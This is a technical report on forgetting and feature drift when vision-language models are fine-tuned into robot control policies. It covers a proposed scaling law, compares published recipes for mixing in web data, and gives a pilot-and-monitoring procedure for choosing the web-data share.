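A scaling law for forgetting in VLAs needs separate terms for data volume and training steps. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with the same number of updates on either 200 repeated examples or a larger set seen once, and the repeated examples caused less forgetting on MMLU. The number of updates therefore doesn't determine forgetting by itself. Training length still matters, but each step has less effect as training continues. In *FOREVER* (2026), the loss on old data rose about seven times faster per step early in training than later.

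Wang, Tissue and colleagues describe this slowing with a term that starts at zero and levels off. Adding their term to the forgetting law gives

$$F = E(G) + K\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{(1+Bp)^{\alpha}}\Big[1-(1+cG)^{-\gamma}\Big].$$

Here $F$ is the rise in loss on a fixed set of captioned photographs, $D$ is hours of unique robot data, and $G$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. At a constant rate, $G$ is the rate times the number of steps. The constants $c$ and $\gamma$ control how quickly the effect of training levels off. If every run starts from the same VLM, $N$ doesn't vary, so the constant $K$ absorbs it.

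This combined formula is a proposal that needs testing. $\beta$ now describes the effect of more data at equal training length, so it could be much smaller than in text, or even negative.

The grid of runs described earlier is too small to fit the formula. With only $p$ = 0 and $p$ = 10%, many pairs of $B$ and $\alpha$ fit the results equally well, and the web-data share needed for more robot data depends on both. A better design would combine 750, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 hours of robot data with web-data shares of 0, 2%, 10% and 30%. Covering every combination would take sixteen runs of 100,000 steps each.

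1. Train one additional run on web data alone with the same learning rates. Its change in caption loss gives $E(G)$. This can be negative, because a VLM may get better at captions as it trains on them.
2. Measure $F$ at the same steps in every run. For policies with action tokens, use only the second term of the split caption loss described earlier, which compares words with one another.
3. Fit the six remaining constants, starting the optimizer from many different values. Bethune and colleagues used more than 2,000 starting points and a Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers. They fitted the logarithm of the whole loss, but fitting $F$ directly prevents the large unchanged part from hiding errors.
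4. Refit the formula to random resamples of whole runs, not of single checkpoints, to get a range for each constant.
5. Fit simpler versions with $\beta = 0$ or without the step term. If they predict new runs equally well, the data don't support the extra terms.

If this form fits poorly, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) suggests a more flexible one, in which every constant in a law for overfitting can vary with the mixture. One can then extrapolate from a small set of pilot runs to other mixture shares and training lengths.

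Once the fit is done, the share needed for a larger robot dataset follows from

$$1+Bp' = (1+Bp)\,\big(k^{\beta}h\big)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $h$ is the factor by which longer training increases the bracketed step term. Suppose the fit gives $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.10$ and $B = 50$. Going from 3,000 to 20,000 hours at equal training length ($h = 1$) would raise the required share from 10% to 15.5%. If longer training also increased the step term by 10%, the share would have to be 19%. Uncertainty in $\beta$ matters just as much. With $h = 1$, values of 0.05 and 0.15 give 12.5% and 19%.

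### Testing the law on a larger run

A law that fits the small runs may still fail at 20,000 hours. The test is to record a prediction, then train on 20,000 hours for 667,000 steps at $p$ = 10%, keeping that run out of the fit. This extends the data by a factor of 3.3 and the training length by a factor of 6.7. If the prediction fails, a 100,000-step run on the same data would show whether the data term or the step term is wrong.

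The law's prediction error should be measured as a fraction of the rise in loss. Suppose the VLM starts with a caption loss of 1.50, the law predicts a rise of 0.30, and the measured rise is 0.36. The error of 0.06 is only 3% of the final loss of 1.86, but it is 17% of the rise. The law should also be more accurate than simply assuming that forgetting stays at the level seen in the largest of the small runs. If the loss rose by 0.28 in that run, this assumption would be off by 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the law. That difference of 0.02 is meaningful only if results vary by less than 0.02 across repeated seeds.

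A second large run can test the recommendation itself. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) does this for language models. It fits a law at smaller scales, predicts the best mixture for a larger scale, and trains at that scale to compare the predicted mixture with those chosen by other methods. For a VLA, the second run would use the predicted share $p'$. If the law is right, the data-dependent part of $F$ will match that of the smaller run, while the 10% run will show more forgetting.

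The same runs can be used to fit laws for feature drift and individual skills, with $F$ replaced by 1 − CKA or by the drop in a retrained probe's performance. Both measures have upper limits, so a power law in $D$ is reliable only well below them. Each skill needs its own constants. If $\beta$ is near zero for color but clearly positive for traffic signs, a web-data share chosen from the average caption loss could be more than enough for color and too small for signs.

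## Choosing the share of web data and checking it as robot data grows

A robotics team has to choose a share of web data before it has enough training runs to fit a scaling law, so it will probably start from a published recipe. Several recipes from 2026 use about one part image-text data to nine parts robot data. The recipes differ more than this ratio suggests, because some count samples while others count updates or tokens, and they multiply the text loss by different factors. Their experiments mostly compare using some web data with using none, rather than comparing different shares.

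### Published recipes

*Rho* (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of VLAs from Microsoft Research for two-armed robots. Each pretraining update uses robot data with probability 0.9 and image-text data otherwise, and the text loss has a weight of 0.02. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, also uses a 9:1 ratio, but gives the text loss a weight of 0.1, as Xiaomi does. In the same team's *Qwen-VLA* (2026), image-text data makes up 8.5% of the pretraining mixture. *UniWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) joins a VLM to a video generator and an action module, and trains the VLM on 8.3 million question-answer pairs alongside the robot data. Two other recipes weight the text loss more heavily. GR-3, a VLA from ByteDance, weights the text and action losses equally, and VLAct gives the text loss a weight of 0.5.

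| Model | Share of web data | Weight of text loss | Robot and human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho | 10% of updates | 0.02 | 280 to 300 hours per robot in the second stage of pretraining |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 10% of samples | 0.1 | About 20,000 hours |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 10% | 0.1 | About 38,100 hours |
| Qwen-VLA | 8.5% of the mixture | 0.1 in fine-tuning | Over 11,000 hours from real robots, plus human and simulated data |

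These numbers need to be converted to the same unit before they can be compared. *Qwen-VLA* gives one part of its image-text data as a percentage of tokens. If the whole 8.5% share is measured in tokens, and an image-text sample is twice as long as a robot sample, web data makes up only 4.4% of the samples.

Total hours also overstate the amount of unique data. In *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, 24,808 of the 38,100 hours were generated from 1,933 hours of video of people handling objects. Software removes the person's arms from each video and draws in different two-armed robots, 15 in all, so the same hand movements appear about 13 times on average. For a study of drift, the amount of unique data is closer to the 11,400 hours of robot recordings plus the 1,933 hours of human video.

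Recipes differ even more in the content of their web data than in its share. Rho uses two datasets, RoboPoint and RefSpatial, whose questions are mostly about where objects are and how they relate in space. Its VLM had already trained on RefSpatial and parts of RoboPoint, so co-training mostly repeats earlier training data. Qwen-RobotManip uses 28 million samples that include captions, documents, charts, plain text and descriptions of robot scenes. VLAct found that captions preserved the backbone best. Co-training seems to protect the kinds of answers included in its text data, so two recipes with the same share of web data can preserve different skills.

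### What the share and the loss weight each control

Bagaria and colleagues point out that their 9:1 ratio determines how often the model trains on image-text data, while their weight of 0.02 determines how strongly each of those updates affects the backbone.

The ratio also isn't the web-data share $p$ as defined earlier. A robot update uses 3,072 samples, but an image-text update uses only 384, because its samples are longer. The share of samples is therefore

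$$p = \frac{0.1 \times 384}{0.1 \times 384 + 0.9 \times 3{,}072} \approx 1.4\%.$$

If each batch averages its own loss, the average loss per update is

$$0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{robot}} + 0.1 \times 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{web}} = 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{robot}} + 0.002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{web}}.$$

The coefficient on the robot loss is 450 times larger, but robot data doesn't necessarily have 450 times the influence. One loss measures errors in continuous actions and the other measures the probability of words, so their gradients can differ greatly in size.

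Several combinations of share and weight give the same coefficient on the web loss. The table shows how many web samples each combination uses over 100,000 updates with Rho's batch sizes.

| Updates on web data | Weight of text loss | Coefficient on web loss | Web samples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.002 | 3.84 million |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.002 | 384,000 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 0.002 | 76,800 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 3.84 million |

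In the first three settings, the web gradient on the backbone is about the same size on average. In the third, however, it is applied only once every 500 updates and is 50 times as large, so the features can change a lot between web updates, and the model sees far fewer distinct images. The last setting uses the same images as the first, but its web gradient is ten times as large.

Gradient clipping and the optimizer can both weaken the effect of the loss weight. Rho's training code clips each gradient to a maximum norm of 1. If the unweighted web gradient has a norm of 5, it is clipped to 1 at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 0.02 its norm is 0.1 and it isn't clipped. Reducing the weight fiftyfold therefore shrinks the gradient only tenfold. The optimizer, AdamW, also rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. Because the weight alone doesn't determine the relative strength of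 the web and robot gradients, experimenters should record the norms of both in the backbone.

At a fixed number of updates, raising the share of web updates from 10% to 20% removes 11% of the robot updates. Doubling the weight on web data removes none, but it makes the model rely more heavily on the same web samples. A team with a large pool of web data that has too little effect on the model should try a higher weight first. If the web data covers too few kinds of pictures or questions, neither change will help.

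### What happens without web data

Bagaria and colleagues pretrained models on 15% of their robot data, with and without the image-text batches. They then adapted both models, and a third with no robot pretraining, to new tasks. The table gives success after 20,000 or 40,000 steps of adaptation. RoboEval is a set of eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

| Pretraining | LIBERO, 20,000 steps | RoboEval, 20,000 steps | RoboEval, 40,000 steps |
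|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 54.2% | 61.0% |
| Robot data only | 94.3% | 55.8% | 65.2% |
| Robot and image-text data | 96.3% | 62.3% | 67.3% |

On RoboEval, the advantage from web data shrank from 6.5 points to 2.1 as adaptation continued. Web data seems to have sped up learning of the new tasks more than it improved the final result. Each score comes from at least 2,400 trials, so the standard error of the 2.1-point difference is about 1.2 points, and variation between pretraining runs would add to this uncertainty. If both models made one pass over the robot data, the co-trained model also had about 11% more updates.

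The learning rate mattered at least as much as the web-data share. In a separate comparison, halving the action expert's learning rate during pretraining lowered the 40,000-step score by 3.2 points, and doubling it lowered the score by 4.0 points. A team that tunes the web-data share before settling the learning rates could easily mistake one effect for the other.

*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* tests web data in both pretraining and task fine-tuning, using smaller pretraining runs than the main model's. Its normal recipe includes image-text data only in pretraining. The models were trained on clean scenes from RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They were then tested on similar scenes, on scenes with changes such as clutter and new lighting, and, separately, on instruction following.

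| Test | No web data | Pretraining only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 98.2% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 88.9% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| RoboTwin, clean scenes | 66.5% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| RoboTwin, changed scenes | 54.4% | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| RoboTwin, instruction following | 64.6% | 71.6% | 73.1% |

Including web data in pretraining made little difference on LIBERO, where every model's success rate is close to 100%, but raised RoboTwin success by 6.7 to 8.2 points. Keeping it in fine-tuning raised success from 86.9% to 93.9% on the part of LIBERO-Plus that rewords instructions, but raised overall success by only 1.3 points. A team that wants its policy to handle reworded instructions therefore has some reason to keep web data in fine-tuning, even if the average score hardly changes.

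*UniWAM* reports a much less favorable result on RoboTwin. Adding image questions to the robot data used for pretraining lowered average success on clean and changed scenes from 67.53% to 67.13%. When the mixture also included human video, adding the questions raised success from 71.34% to 71.73%, but both differences are small enough that they could be noise.

The contrast may arise partly because UniWAM's VLM learns during pretraining to describe each recorded movement in a sentence, so its output layer keeps producing words even without web data. The image-text data also differs. About 58% of UniWAM's question-answer pairs concern spatial relations or the location of objects, and its mixture has no general captions, whereas Qwen-RobotManip's does. Nobody has tested either explanation by swapping the datasets.

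All three comparisons measure robot success, so they don't show whether web data reduced drift. Higher success could mean that the backbone kept its old skills or that it learned new ones from the image-text data. The first explanation is more plausible for Rho than for the others, because its VLM had already trained on much of the same data before robot training. Running CKA and retrained probes on the existing checkpoints would show which explanation is right without further policy training.

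These experiments also only compare training with and without web data. They can't show whether 5% would protect the backbone as well as 10%, or whether 30% would protect it better. The even mixture that failed to protect the VLM in *TwinBrainVLA* is also only one ratio.

*UniWAM* varies the amount of robot data and includes image questions in every run. As robot data grew from 250 to about 5,000 hours, average task completion on changed RoboTwin scenes rose from 0.35 to 0.67. But there are no matching runs with a different share of web data, so the result doesn't show whether web data becomes more or less important as robot data grows. Repeating just the 500-hour and 5,000-hour runs without image questions would give a first answer.

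A pilot study that tests only familiar scenes could miss an effect of more robot data or a different web-data share. Qwen-RobotManip pretrained models on between 1% and 100% of its recordings, then fine-tuned each one on clean RoboTwin scenes. Success in changed scenes rose steadily with the amount of pretraining data, reaching 56.6% in one control mode, but success in clean scenes showed no clear trend.

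### Why co-training can lower robot success

In the comparison described earlier, Dalal and colleagues' policy scored 12.5 points lower on LIBERO-PRO after co-training with the action expert's gradients blocked than after ordinary fine-tuning. The co-trained version used one image-text sample for every three robot samples ($p$ = 25%), and it also scored lower on LIBERO-Plus.

Their action probes suggest that this happened because web data helped preserve the backbone's old features while the training failed to produce the new ones needed for control.

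The recipe changed both the web data and the gradient blocking, so this result doesn't show that a 25% share is too high. A run with the same share and unblocked gradients would separate their effects. Still, the result is a good reason to set a minimum for robot success when raising the share.

### Limiting changes to the backbone

Limiting how much robot training changes the backbone can also reduce drift, without adding web data. Driess and colleagues train the backbone on action tokens and web data but block the action expert's gradients from reaching it. They report better results with this block than without it, while their policy with a frozen backbone never succeeded.

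Wall-OSS-0.5, another VLA, gave the opposite result. After 70,000 steps, the version that let all gradients through did better than the version that blocked the expert's gradients.

The length of training may explain part of this conflict. Blocking the expert's gradients protects the backbone while the expert is still untrained. After tens of thousands of steps, the expert has learned to produce reasonable actions, and its gradients may show which visual details matter for control. If so, a permanent block would help early in training but hurt later.

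The training recipe in *Qwen-VLA* fits this account. The Qwen team first trains the action module to turn instructions into movements, with the VLM frozen and without images. The team then unfreezes the VLM and trains both parts together. One reason the team gives for this order is that noisy gradients from a new action module may disturb the VLM's pretrained features.

The two studies may also differ in how much the backbone learns about control from sources other than the expert's gradients. Blocking those gradients does little harm when the backbone is also trained with a strong loss on action tokens. If that loss is weak, the gradients may be the backbone's main source of information about movement, which would also fit Dalal and colleagues' result.

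Three runs could test the role of timing. One would block the expert's gradients throughout, one would never block them, and one would block them for only the first 10,000 steps. If timing is the main cause, the third run should match or exceed the second run's success by step 70,000, with less drift in the early checkpoints. The test would need to measure drift as well as final success, because runs with the same score can drift by very different amounts.

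Rho instead lets the gradients reach the backbone, but at a low learning rate. During pretraining, the backbone's peak rate is $10^{-6}$, a hundredth of the action expert's. The expert takes its input from the output of block 14 of the language model's 32 blocks, so the action loss cannot change the last 18. Robot training does change the features that reach those blocks, and training on web data lets them adjust to the changed features.

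This protection ends when Bagaria and colleagues fine-tune the model on a particular task. They remove the image-text data and train the backbone and the expert at the same peak learning rate, $10^{-4}$. The backbone's rate is then a hundred times higher than in pretraining, without a web loss to limit the change. Even if Rho's drift is small at the end of pretraining, the fine-tuned policy that controls the robot could have drifted much further.

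Hancock and colleagues write actions as sentences, which changes what the backbone learns from. Robot results in *UniWAM* support this idea. In models without large-scale pretraining, letting the VLM train raised average RoboTwin success from 42.61% to 46.49%, and adding the sentences raised it to 51.74%. A plot of the VLM's features also shows more overlap between robot and human recordings with the sentences than without them. This suggests that the features of the two kinds of recording are more similar, but it doesn't show how far either set has moved from those of the original VLM.

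Partial freezing can also matter. In VLAct's freezing experiment, success on LIBERO-Plus ranged from 78.9% to 82.6%, though this again measures success rather than drift. Low-rank updates helped in some of the comparisons above, mainly when the model trained on image-text questions.

Dalal and colleagues' drift penalty is the most direct of these methods, but it takes extra computing power to run a frozen copy of the VLM on every training sample. A team could use less by applying the penalty to only a fraction of the batches.

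### A procedure for a growing dataset

For the hypothetical run used throughout this report, with 20,000 hours of robot data, a batch size of 256 and 667,000 steps at $p$ = 10%, a team could use a text-loss weight of 0.1. Two large recipes combine that weight with a 9:1 ratio, but neither shows that these values are best, so both are only starting points.

1. Pilot at two data sizes. Train on 300 and 1,200 hours, with web-data shares of 0, 10% and 30%. Give every run 2.1 passes over its robot data, as in the full run. At a 10% share, this takes 10,000 steps for the small dataset and 40,000 for the large one. All six runs together take about 159,000 steps, or 24% of the full run.

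2. Set the tolerances before looking at the results. They should cover the loss on outside captions, a few retrained probes, the comparison of "yes" with "no", and success on OOD robot tests. For example, the team might accept a rise of 0.20 in caption loss and a fall of 3 points in a probe for object category. Each tolerance has to be larger than the spread between seeds, so at least one pilot setting needs repeating.

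3. Predict the full run in two ways. Suppose that at $p$ = 10% the caption loss rises by 0.10 with 300 hours and by 0.13 with 1,200 hours. If every fourfold increase in data multiplies the rise by 1.3, it will be 0.22 at 20,000 hours. If every fourfold increase adds 0.03, it will be 0.19. The first prediction exceeds the tolerance of 0.20 and the second doesn't. Two data sizes can't show which pattern is right, so the team should either add a third pilot size or begin with a higher share.

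4. Check the full run early. At step 40,000, compare it with the larger pilot at the same share, using the constant part of the learning-rate schedule in both. The two have then had the same number of updates, but the pilot has repeated its robot data and the full run has not. A large difference in drift would be a first sign that new robot data changes the backbone more, or less, than repeated data does.

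5. Continue to monitor at regular checkpoints. The inexpensive measures, such as caption loss and CKA, can run at every checkpoint, and the robot tests at every fifth. CKA needs no tolerance of its own, because some drift is useful. A sudden rise in 1 − CKA is a reason to run the full set of probes.

When a measure crosses its tolerance, the loss on the web training samples helps identify the cause. If that loss is also rising, the web data has too little influence on training. If it is low while the loss on outside captions rises, the model is learning the web samples but losing its broader vision-language ability.

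| What crosses its tolerance | Loss on web training samples | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Caption loss and most text skills | Rising | Double the text-loss weight, then raise the share |
| Caption loss on outside pictures | Low or falling | Add new pictures to the web pool |
| One skill, such as recognizing signs | Steady | Add samples of that skill at the same share |
| Several probes in the first few thousand steps | Steady or rising | Lower the backbone's learning rate, or block the expert's gradients until it has trained |
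| OOD success, while text skills and probes hold | Steady | Lower the share or the weight, and let more of the action gradient through |

The team should test each change on a short branch before applying it to the whole run. Starting from the last checkpoint within tolerance, it trains one branch with the old settings and one with the new, using the same number of robot samples for both. If the new settings raise the share of web data from 10% to 15%, for instance, that branch needs about 6% more steps. The team keeps the change if the measure improves by more than the spread between seeds and OOD success stays within its tolerance. Going from 10% to 15% is a sensible first attempt because the earlier scaling-law example put the share needed at 20,000 hours between 12.5% and 19%.

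The web pool may also have to grow, to avoid the overfitting to repeated samples described earlier. The planned run would go through a pool of 500,000 samples 34 times, but a pool as large as UniWAM's only about twice.

The team should continue the checks through task fine-tuning and compare the results with those of the original VLM. If it removes web data at that stage, as Rho and Qwen-RobotManip do by default, it should also train a version that keeps the web data and compare the two on reworded instructions.
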